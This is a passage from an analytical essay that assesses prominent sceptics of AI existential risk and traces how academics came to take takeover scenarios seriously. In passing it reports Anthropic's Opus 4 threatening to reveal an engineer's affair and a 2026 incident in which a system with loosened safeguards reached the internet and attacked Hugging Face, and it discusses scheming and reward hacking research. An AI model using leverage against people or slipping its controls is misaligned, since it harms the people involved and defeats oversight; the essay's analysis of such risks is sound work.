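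Pinker also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit, because he thinks people can only define it relative to particular goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in 2022 that the worry doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined, because a machine that thought like Einstein but much faster would deserve to be called superintelligent.

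### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He has dismissed the danger more firmly than the other prominent sceptics. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*), and told the BBC that fear of a takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*). Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he still considers extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive".

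One of his reasons is the same as Pinker's. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people who lie, compete and try to stay alive. When Anthropic's Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair, it may have been following a pattern it learned from such writing, which would mean that AI can pick up human tendencies without evolving.

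His other reason is that he thinks language models are a dead end. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he said that "AI sucks" because systems that manipulate language well fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). He has made this claim in forms that others can check.

In a January 2022 podcast with Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object on a table. Anyone who pushes the table knows that the object will move with it. LeCun said that no text explains this, so a language model would never learn it, however large it became. By 2023 ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly. The models also handled variations that LeCun hadn't mentioned, which weakens the possible defense that they had only learned the answer from the podcast, through later training data.

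In 2023 he also gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand:

- 1,000 tokens: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- 10,000 tokens: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

Long chains of reasoning should therefore almost always fail. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model never notices a mistake. If the model catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to one in 100,000, and the chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an uncorrected error rises to about 90%. Later models check their work and start again when an approach fails. They now complete software tasks that take people hours, and a large group of AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes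 problem, which would have looked impossible under the formula.

LeCun was right that developers would need more than just larger amounts of text. They now also reward models for correct answers and give them tools, so he can argue that the successful systems are not quite the ones he criticised. In January 2025 he predicted that the current approach would last another three to five years, which can be checked between 2028 and 2030.

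Even if LeCun turns out to be right about the limits of language models, that would be little reason to dismiss the danger, because he runs a company that is trying to replace them with something that can reach human-like intelligence. If the company succeeds, those limits will no longer protect anyone, and his reassurance will depend on the argument about motives and on safeguards that nobody has tested at that level.

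This makes his probability of under 0.01% hard to defend. If he accepts that companies will build highly capable systems and want to use them, and that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, he accepts three of Carlsmith's six premises. The other three would need an average probability below 5%, since 0.046 × 0.046 × 0.046 ≈ 0.0001. He would have to be very confident that all three are false, or almost certain that one of them is. His forecasts about language models don't suggest that his confidence deserves that much trust.

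### Marcus on extinction by 2030

Marcus disagrees with LeCun about how much there is to fear from AI, though the two are often grouped together. In October 2026 he warned that AI will cost lives and that companies can't be left to police themselves (Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). His advice on Yudkowsky and Soares's book was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" (Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die*).

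What he does dismiss is Coxon's claim that humanity might not survive the decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, separates the parts of Coxon's testimony with more care than most journalists did. Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years and can report what people there believe, but Marcus sees less reason to think that they have broad expertise about how the world works. He then gives several reasons why extinction by 2030 won't happen:

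- AI systems aren't superintelligent yet, though he presumes they eventually will be.
- He doesn't believe they are trying to take over, now or any time soon.
- People could unplug them.
- Even a superintelligent system with a motive would need some way to kill every human, and he has never seen anyone from the movement explain this with "nuance and sophistication".

This is convincing for a deadline of 2030. All the obstacles would have to be overcome within about four years, and even the domain experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at only 0.02%. Most of the case is weaker for later deadlines. By Marcus's own account, the first obstacle is temporary, and the second may be. Unplugging AI gets harder as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on it. Marcus also thinks people who warn of the danger imagine a war they know nothing about, but Yudkowsky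 and Soares's story centers on an engineered virus and growing dependence on machines. His fourth point applies only to extinction, not to takeover in general.

### Marcus's forecasts

Marcus publishes more dated predictions than almost anyone else in this debate and goes back to review them, which few of the people who warn of the danger do. At the start of 2025 he listed 17 high-confidence predictions, and a year later he counted 16 of them correct (Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*). He had predicted, for example, that AGI would not arrive in 2025, that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses, and that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

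Marcus gave himself the score of 16 out of 17, and it is less impressive than it looks. In nine of the 17 predictions, as he lists them in *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI*, he predicted that something would continue, such as hallucinations (made-up facts), copyright lawsuits or weak regulation in the United States. Over a single year, it is hard to do better than predicting no change, as the participants in the 2022 tournament found. Several of the other predictions are hard to score, because people can disagree about what counts as "far from reliable".

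*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, is an outside attempt to score Marcus that covers much more. It used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of his posts and judge them against the evidence up to March 2026. The models judged him right more often than wrong, and most accurate about specific, technical faults in AI systems. But it is easier to correctly identify a fault in a current model than to predict that the fault will last.

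Marcus has done worse at the harder task. He once showed that GPT-2, an early language model, would continue "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and concluded that the whole approach had so far failed. The blogger Scott Alexander bet that larger models would fix such errors (Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*), and they did. In February 2025 Marcus was still publishing examples of tasks that models failed, though a better model could already do them. Benjamin Todd, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, repeated Marcus's request for a table of every US state. GPT-4o left several out, while o1, available to anyone for $20 a month, listed all 50.

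Marcus has also misjudged investors. He doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion. In Marcus (2026), *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, but argues that a fall in technology shares finally bears out his warnings about the industry's finances. In the same article, on 13 November, he wrote that Anthropic would now be lucky to be worth $1.5 trillion when it went public. Six days later, it ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

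His longer-term forecasts are still unresolved. In 2022 he named five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. The Next Web (2022) lists them from the easiest for most people to the hardest: following a film's plot, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems have made a lot of progress on the last of these, and his prediction about cooking looks safer.

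He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if it does and Brundage gives $20,000 if it doesn't. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is more than about 91% sure that AI will succeed (20,000 / 22,000), while Marcus needs to think there is only about a 9% chance that it will fail. If Marcus wins, it will show that Brundage was too confident, but not that Marcus expected AI to fail.

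### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who object to using p(doom) in policy, have the most developed sceptical position. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They present their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation, and a reader can accept one of these without the others.

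The prediction depends on how inventions spread. In the slides for Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, he separates four stages:

1. Invention: researchers develop a new method or ability, such as language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI.
3. Early adoption: individuals start using the products, for instance to make simple apps.
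4. Adaptation: people and organisations change how they work to take full advantage of it.

Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last one much. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around the new motors. Hospitals and power companies have further reasons to go slowly, since their mistakes can kill people and regulators oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this delay to give society time to notice problems and fix them. If they are right, the second and fifth of Carlsmith's steps are much less likely to happen quickly.

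They also think tests of ability exaggerate how useful AI is. In a 2026 paper with colleagues, they propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center (2026)). Imagine two agents that each succeed 90% of the time on ten tasks. One always fails the same task, so its owner can give that task to a person. The other fails each task one time in ten, at random, so its owner has to check everything. A company could hand work over to the first agent much sooner, even though both are equally accurate.

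Critics doubt that past inventions are a good guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the pair's assurance that they aren't understating AI's impact. A capable AI system might help an organisation adapt to using it, whereas electricity couldn't help to redesign factories. People can also start using a chatbot at work without waiting for new machinery or their employer's permission. The theory is least reassuring about AI companies, which can use new systems the day they invent them.

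The evidence since April 2025 is mixed. AI has advanced faster at the first stage than most forecasters expected, which doesn't contradict a theory about the later stages. Revenue at the leading companies grew about twice as fast as the median forecaster in the AI Digest survey predicted, while driverless taxis have spread slowly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* reports that models still struggle with complex real-world work, including in experiments where AI managers ran a café and a shop. It treats the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

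The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tests the claim that people can stay in control. The account given by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, fits the normal view well. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) reports her observation that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the system a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

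But that last condition matters, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organisations to monitor their AI systems and limit what those systems can reach, and one of the world's leading AI companies did neither well enough. The incident also happened where a new system was first tested, before slow adoption could protect anybody. It counts against their claim that society can manage without strong new rules, but it doesn't refute their view that AI is a normal technology, because normal technologies have serious accidents too, and companies usually learn from them.

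It is hard to say what evidence would refute the view as a whole. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers had moved towards their position because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product is little evidence of a technology's long-term path. This is consistent, but the same reasoning lets them discount a single product that impresses everyone. They describe the debate as one between worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to those who hold it. The 2025 essay does make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, and that it will not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did both, the case for easy human control would be much weaker.

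### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, in a sold-out concert hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*), and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

A viewer who commented on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought the sceptics argued better overall, but credited Bengio with three good points. The first was that language models had improved faster than most people expected, which leaves less time to adapt. The second was that oil companies had known about global warming, so the public can't rely on companies to act on risks they know about. The third was that people won't prepare for a danger they refuse to acknowledge. The viewer thought one of the sceptics' best points was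 that AI will probably help with other existential risks.

Both points can be true. If AI added two percentage points to the risk of extinction and removed three by preventing pandemics, it would pose an existential threat and still make humanity safer. The motion didn't say how large a risk had to be to count as a threat, so somebody who put the risk at 1% could have voted either way.

On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark talked about AI's unparalleled "blast radius" without giving a credible mechanism for extinction (*Munk Debate on AI Commentary*). Marcus made the same complaint about Coxon three years later.

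*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33% opposed it. The sceptics gained 4% afterwards and so won the debate, although a clear majority still supported the motion (Global Nerdy). If the gain was four percentage points, the final vote was about 63% to 37%.

A vote like this can't show who is right about AI, and it barely shows who argued better. The side that starts ahead has more supporters to lose. Suppose each side persuaded 12% of the people who had disagreed with it:

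- Supporters lost: 12% of 67 = 8.0 points
- Supporters gained: 12% of 33 = 4.0 points
- Net change: 4.0 points towards the sceptics

Two equally persuasive teams would therefore have produced the result in Toronto.

### The four tests again

| Speaker | Relevant competence | Track record | Interests | Argument others can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinker | Human psychology; little on how training shapes AI | Few precise predictions about AI | Well known for books about human progress | Yes. The point about misread orders holds up better than the one about motives |
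| LeCun | How neural networks learn; less on institutions | Pioneered neural networks; clear misses on language models | Runs a company with a rival approach | Yes, and later models have undermined part of it |
| Marcus | Cognitive science and the faults of AI models | Many dated forecasts; good over one year, worse on investors and on which faults would last | Has a large newsletter built on scepticism | Yes, and it is strong for 2030 but not for later dates |
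| Narayanan and Kapoor | How AI performs in practice; wide reading on past technologies | Few dated forecasts | A newsletter and a planned book on the thesis | Mostly. The mechanism is clear, but it is hard to say what would refute the whole view |

### Faults on both sides

Some people who dismiss the danger treat "not yet" as if it meant "never". In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits 2026 better, because several companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. Marcus mostly avoids the mistake by saying which of his claims are about the present. Coxon makes the opposite mistake when he moves from a danger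 that might come eventually to a deadline of 2030.

People who dismiss the danger often use ridicule, which readers can't check because it has no premises. Pinker mentions that Amazon customers who viewed a book by the astronomer Martin Rees on global dangers also viewed an oral history of a zombie war, but this has no bearing on whether Rees is right. Like a frightening scenario, a joke of this kind can change how an audience feels without giving it any evidence.

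The most damaging fault is answering a weaker argument than the one opponents make. Pinker and LeCun both devote much of their argument to machines with a human lust for power, although Bostrom had explained by 2012 why the danger doesn't depend on such a lust. Ball similarly asks whether the people who warn of the danger have nothing more than the hacking incident Coxon mentioned on CNN, although they have published much longer arguments. On the other side, Hinton's bus comparison relied on the number that Huang was disputing.

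False precision also appears at both ends. LeCun has no better basis for a figure below 0.01% than Yampolskiy has for one above 99%.

People on both sides also dismiss opponents by questioning their motives. To their credit, Marcus and Ball don't do this to Coxon. Both think he is sincere, and Marcus defends him against false claims about how long he worked at Anthropic and unsupported claims that he was a Democratic operative. Accusations of bad motives are common enough that Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes his own investments and lack of ties to AI companies before scoring the predictions of a well-known critic of the industry. One of those predictions, from 2024, was that Meta, Google and Microsoft were dying, which anyone can check against the companies' accounts regardless of Luu's investments.

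## How academics came to take takeover scenarios seriously

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently, most academics dismissed AI alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic".

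New institutes, large grants, arguments and the rapid improvement of AI all contributed to academics taking takeover scenarios seriously. How much their change of view should influence an outsider depends on which of these factors persuaded them.

### The institutes and their money

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford University in 2005 as a three-year project under Nick Bostrom. Its first funding came from James Martin, a technology writer. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and FHI got a small part of it.

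In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Sandberg, who worked at FHI, recalls that its first major project was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities rather than AI. Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to bring in money. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

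Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in 2012. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the administrator of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so Cambridge's interest in the subject wasn't independent of Oxford's.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), led by Stuart Russell, announced on 29 August 2016 that Open Philanthropy was giving it $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy wrote in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that it wanted to establish AI safety as a field, and hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within AI research. The funder knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks than Russell, and understood that he wouldn't announce such a centre without substantial new funding.

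CHAI's renewal grant was more than twice as large (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The table combines these grants with Sandberg's figures for FHI.

| Date | Recipient | Funder | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2012 | FHI | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
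| 2012–2014 | FHI | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million |
| 2015 | FHI researchers | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| 2016 | CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |
| 2021 | CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $12.0 million |

This money could well explain why so many younger researchers were able to make a career of the subject, but most of it arrived after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, too late to explain why Bostrom or Russell started to worry.

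FHI reached about 40 staff before the pandemic, but the 2018 grant went largely unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, but admits that FHI neglected university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university.

### From philosophy to computer science

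Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science. FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences, but the idea also needed translating into problems that a computer scientist could work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits much of that translation to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five of them:

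- avoiding harmful side effects on the way to a goal
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted
- supervising work that people can't check in full
- letting a system try new things without causing a disaster
- keeping a system reliable in situations unlike those it trained on

A researcher can work on any of these problems without having an opinion about takeover, because they also matter to ordinary businesses, such as a company that sells warehouse robots. This made the field much easier to join. The number of people working on "AI safety" is therefore a poor measure of how many expect a takeover.

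In 2021 the field still had no conference of its own, but *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes its workshops as a regular fixture at the major AI conferences. Much of the discussion took place elsewhere, including on LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of a blog FHI helped to start in 2006. Many alignment researchers now publish there. Its moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, and users vote posts up or down. Fellowships bring in new people, and Transformer reports that applications to one, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), rose about twentyfold in three years.

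### Three changes of mind

Russell began to worry long before most of his colleagues. In the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, he and Peter Norvig already asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes telling an audience at a London art gallery in 2013 that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in humanity's future. In September 2013, he gave the keynote at an FHI conference on the philosophy of AI.

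His reason was that researchers in his own field build machines that pursue whatever objective people give them, but people can't write down everything they care about. A more capable machine will therefore pursue an incomplete objective more effectively, and do more damage. As a remedy, CHAI proposed training machines to work out what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*).

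Hinton changed his mind because AI improved faster than he had expected. In May 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. He told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He took this as a sign that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Copies of a digital model can also share everything they learn with one another, whereas people have to explain things in words.

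Bengio wrote on his website in August 2023 that ChatGPT had changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and was now 90% confident that it would take between 5 and 20 years. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable.

Hinton and Bengio were both surprised by how capable AI had become, which is evidence for the first step of Carlsmith's argument, that highly capable systems can be built, but not for the later steps, that such systems will seek power and that humanity would lose to them. They rely on arguments that Bostrom and Russell had been making for years to support those later steps. Coming to these arguments late needn't be irrational, because people have little reason to study a danger closely when they think it is a century away, and good reason to start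 once it seems close.

Their agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be, because they are longtime colleagues who reacted to nearly the same models within a few months of each other. LeCun saw those models too and wasn't persuaded. By their own accounts, the two colleagues had misjudged the pace of their field by decades, so their new timelines deserve some caution.

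### Evidence from the models' behaviour

More recently, the behaviour of AI systems has given academics a reason for concern that doesn't depend on philosophy or forecasts. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments such as Bostrom's. Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical work, saying there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. Now that such models exist, he thinks the best work is all empirical.

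Experiments can also change the argument itself. Jamie Bernardi, another interviewee, suggested that an AI system might seek power because it learned to do so from humans, rather than because of instrumental convergence. If so, developers might reduce the danger by changing what the system learns from. That wouldn't help if any capable planner would discover for itself that power is useful.

The people who run these experiments often expect to find something alarming. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with the attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers saw what they hoped to see. According to the paper, most of the work on scheming comes from a small, tight-knit group of people who expect superintelligence soon, so it could suffer from the same bias.

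This is a good reason for sceptics to repeat the experiments themselves. It applies less to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because nobody set that up to prove a point about rogue AI. Incidents like this should persuade a cautious academic more than laboratory tests do, although they are harder to interpret because nobody controlled the conditions.

### How the community sustains itself

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who did the research at Princeton, explain the rise of AI safety in social terms. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, meaning that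 they observed how the community works. As Princeton CITP summarises the project, they studied four "core sites":

- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

They claim that the community's recruitment and its research reinforce each other. Their opening example is a computer science student who wants to do good, joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. At each stage the student learns about the danger and becomes more attached to the people who teach it. The community then gains a member who can write forecasts, papers and forum posts that attract the next student.

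Insiders recognise this process. The LessWrong post *Now What?* mentions the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" (EA is effective altruism) that anyone who recruits two similar people into the field has doubled their impact. The post points out that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research.

Funding speeds the process up. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to these causes through his FTX Future Fund, which paid for research, media and community projects. His exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community remained strong.

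I find their description convincing, but most of it would fit any successful field. Cancer researchers also recruit students, give career advice, hold conferences and award prizes, and their results help attract more students. The important question is whether a community can still find out that it is wrong. Prize competitions don't always produce agreement. For example, the 2022 forecasting tournament paid people for persuasive arguments, and neither side changed its view much.

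The critics also belong to a community. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* called "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argue that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. A reader who discounts the safety community's views because of its shared commitments should discount the critics' views equally.

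### A theory of intellectual movements

Sociologists have studied how other unpopular ideas became respectable. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) propose four conditions that help a movement emerge, gain prestige and become stable. AI safety meets all four fairly well.

| A movement does better when | In AI safety |
| --- | --- |
| Respected researchers are dissatisfied with the direction of their field | Russell, and later Hinton and Bengio |
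| It can obtain jobs, money and prestige | FHI, CHAI and their grants |
| People have places to meet, learn and recruit | Workshops, fellowships, student groups and LessWrong |
| It presents its ideas in terms that its audience cares about | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |

Field cites some direct evidence for the last condition from about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers in 2022. The researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing.

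The same conditions would help a false idea as much as a true one, so meeting them is no evidence that an idea is true or false. They also leave out the release of ChatGPT, which probably did the most to change academic opinion. If jobs, grants and meeting places were enough, interest should have taken off around 2018, when FHI received its largest grant, but Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. A social theory can explain why a community was ready for newcomers by then, but not why so many came, which depended on the technology.

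### Insularity and the replies to it

People inside the field make many of the same criticisms as outsiders. Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees called the field too insular, and four thought its members didn't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. The interviewees also disagreed about takeover by misaligned AI, with seven accepting the story to some degree and two explicitly rejecting it. That is more dissent than Ahmed and colleagues' account might suggest, though all 17 at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk.

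People who defend the field's insularity usually point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that AI research changes as much in that time as most fields do in three years. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to assess applicants he already knows. The field also worked almost alone for close to a decade, so its members were very likely to know one another.

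These reasons are understandable, but they don't make the resulting agreement more informative. If researchers hire people they know and publish where their friends will read their work, they will hear fewer objections. In 2023 Krueger listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at ordinary machine learning conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

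Ties with universities have grown since then. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. More students want to study AI safety, and some academics who work on language have moved into fashionable safety topics partly because students need advisers and funders need people to give grants to.

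*Mind the Gap!* analysed more than 6,000 papers and found only fragile connections between AI safety and its closest academic neighbour, AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms such as discrimination. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes the complaint that safety's ties to effective altruism encouraged people to think alike and shut out others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring safety researchers to share their materials publicly and document their attempts to break their own results. This seems a better remedy than asking researchers to change who they associate with, because an outsider could then check a claim without first joining the community.

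### Does knowledge make experts worry?

One common explanation for scepticism is that most AI experts don't know the arguments. Field's survey of 111 experts appears to support this. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. The abstract also reports that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

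The detailed results are less striking, because the 21% includes only those who said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more.

The 78% (77% in the results table) also doesn't mean that most respondents side with those who warn of a takeover. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent if a respondent thinks the risks deserve attention but get too much of it, which some of them could.

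Familiarity with AI safety concepts is weakly linked to concern. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some differences were larger. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than humans, thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Because they know the terms and worry about the danger, they could account for much of the pattern. A simple check would be to recalculate the results without them.

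Even a strong link wouldn't show that knowledge makes people worry, because worried people may seek out the knowledge. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers are worried. Half of the worried ones read about AI safety, and so do a tenth of the rest:

- Informed: 10 worried and 8 unworried, so 56% are worried
- Uninformed: 10 worried and 72 unworried, so 12% are worried

The informed are more than four times as likely to be worried, although nobody in the example changed their mind.

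Field's survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. If their answers were as spread out as before, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest effect, and a few minutes of reading is weak evidence about the effect of months of study.

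Other evidence suggests that knowledge alone changes few minds. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly changed their estimates after weeks of study, and AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject were only slightly more worried than the rest. Bengio's account partly fits the other explanation better, because he became alarmed about the pace of progress before he read more about safety. That reading then seems to have worried him more, so both explanations can apply to the same person.

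A better test would be to offer places on an introductory course by lottery, then ask the winners and the losers how worried they are about AI takeover, before the course and a year later. If learning about the subject persuades people, the winners should become more worried than the losers. A course that already attracts worried people, such as MATS, would be a poor place to try this.

### What the origin of a belief can show

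Some critics go further than Ahmed and colleagues. *Whose Safety?* (2026) also draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that the intellectual roots of AI safety are connected to a second wave of eugenics. They trace the link through a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority).

If this history is entirely correct, it might explain why certain people chose to study AI takeover, and it could be a good reason to ask whose interests they have in mind. But we couldn't learn from it whether training gives AI systems goals that their developers didn't intend. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. Correlation, for example, is still a sound statistical method even though the eugenicist Francis Galton helped to invent it.

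It is a mistake to believe a claim because a respectable institution studies it. Open Philanthropy funded a centre at Berkeley partly to make AI safety more respectable, so the centre's existence is weak evidence that academics had examined the danger and found it real. Stuart Russell's willingness to lead the centre is some evidence of his own view.

How experts came to hold a belief matters to listeners who can't assess the arguments and rely on how many experts agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if people join a field because they already hold the belief, if those who stop believing it leave, or if newcomers defer to a few leaders. Sandberg recalls that FHI offered to extend the contracts of only about 30% of the people it hired. He says this favoured those who loved the work, but such a system could also favour those who agreed with their colleagues.

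The earlier sceptical majority had the same weakness. Many academics dismissed AI safety as fringe without studying it, and as late as Field's survey, 70% of the academic respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Their agreement also deserved little weight, because most of them would probably have dismissed the idea whether or not it was sound.

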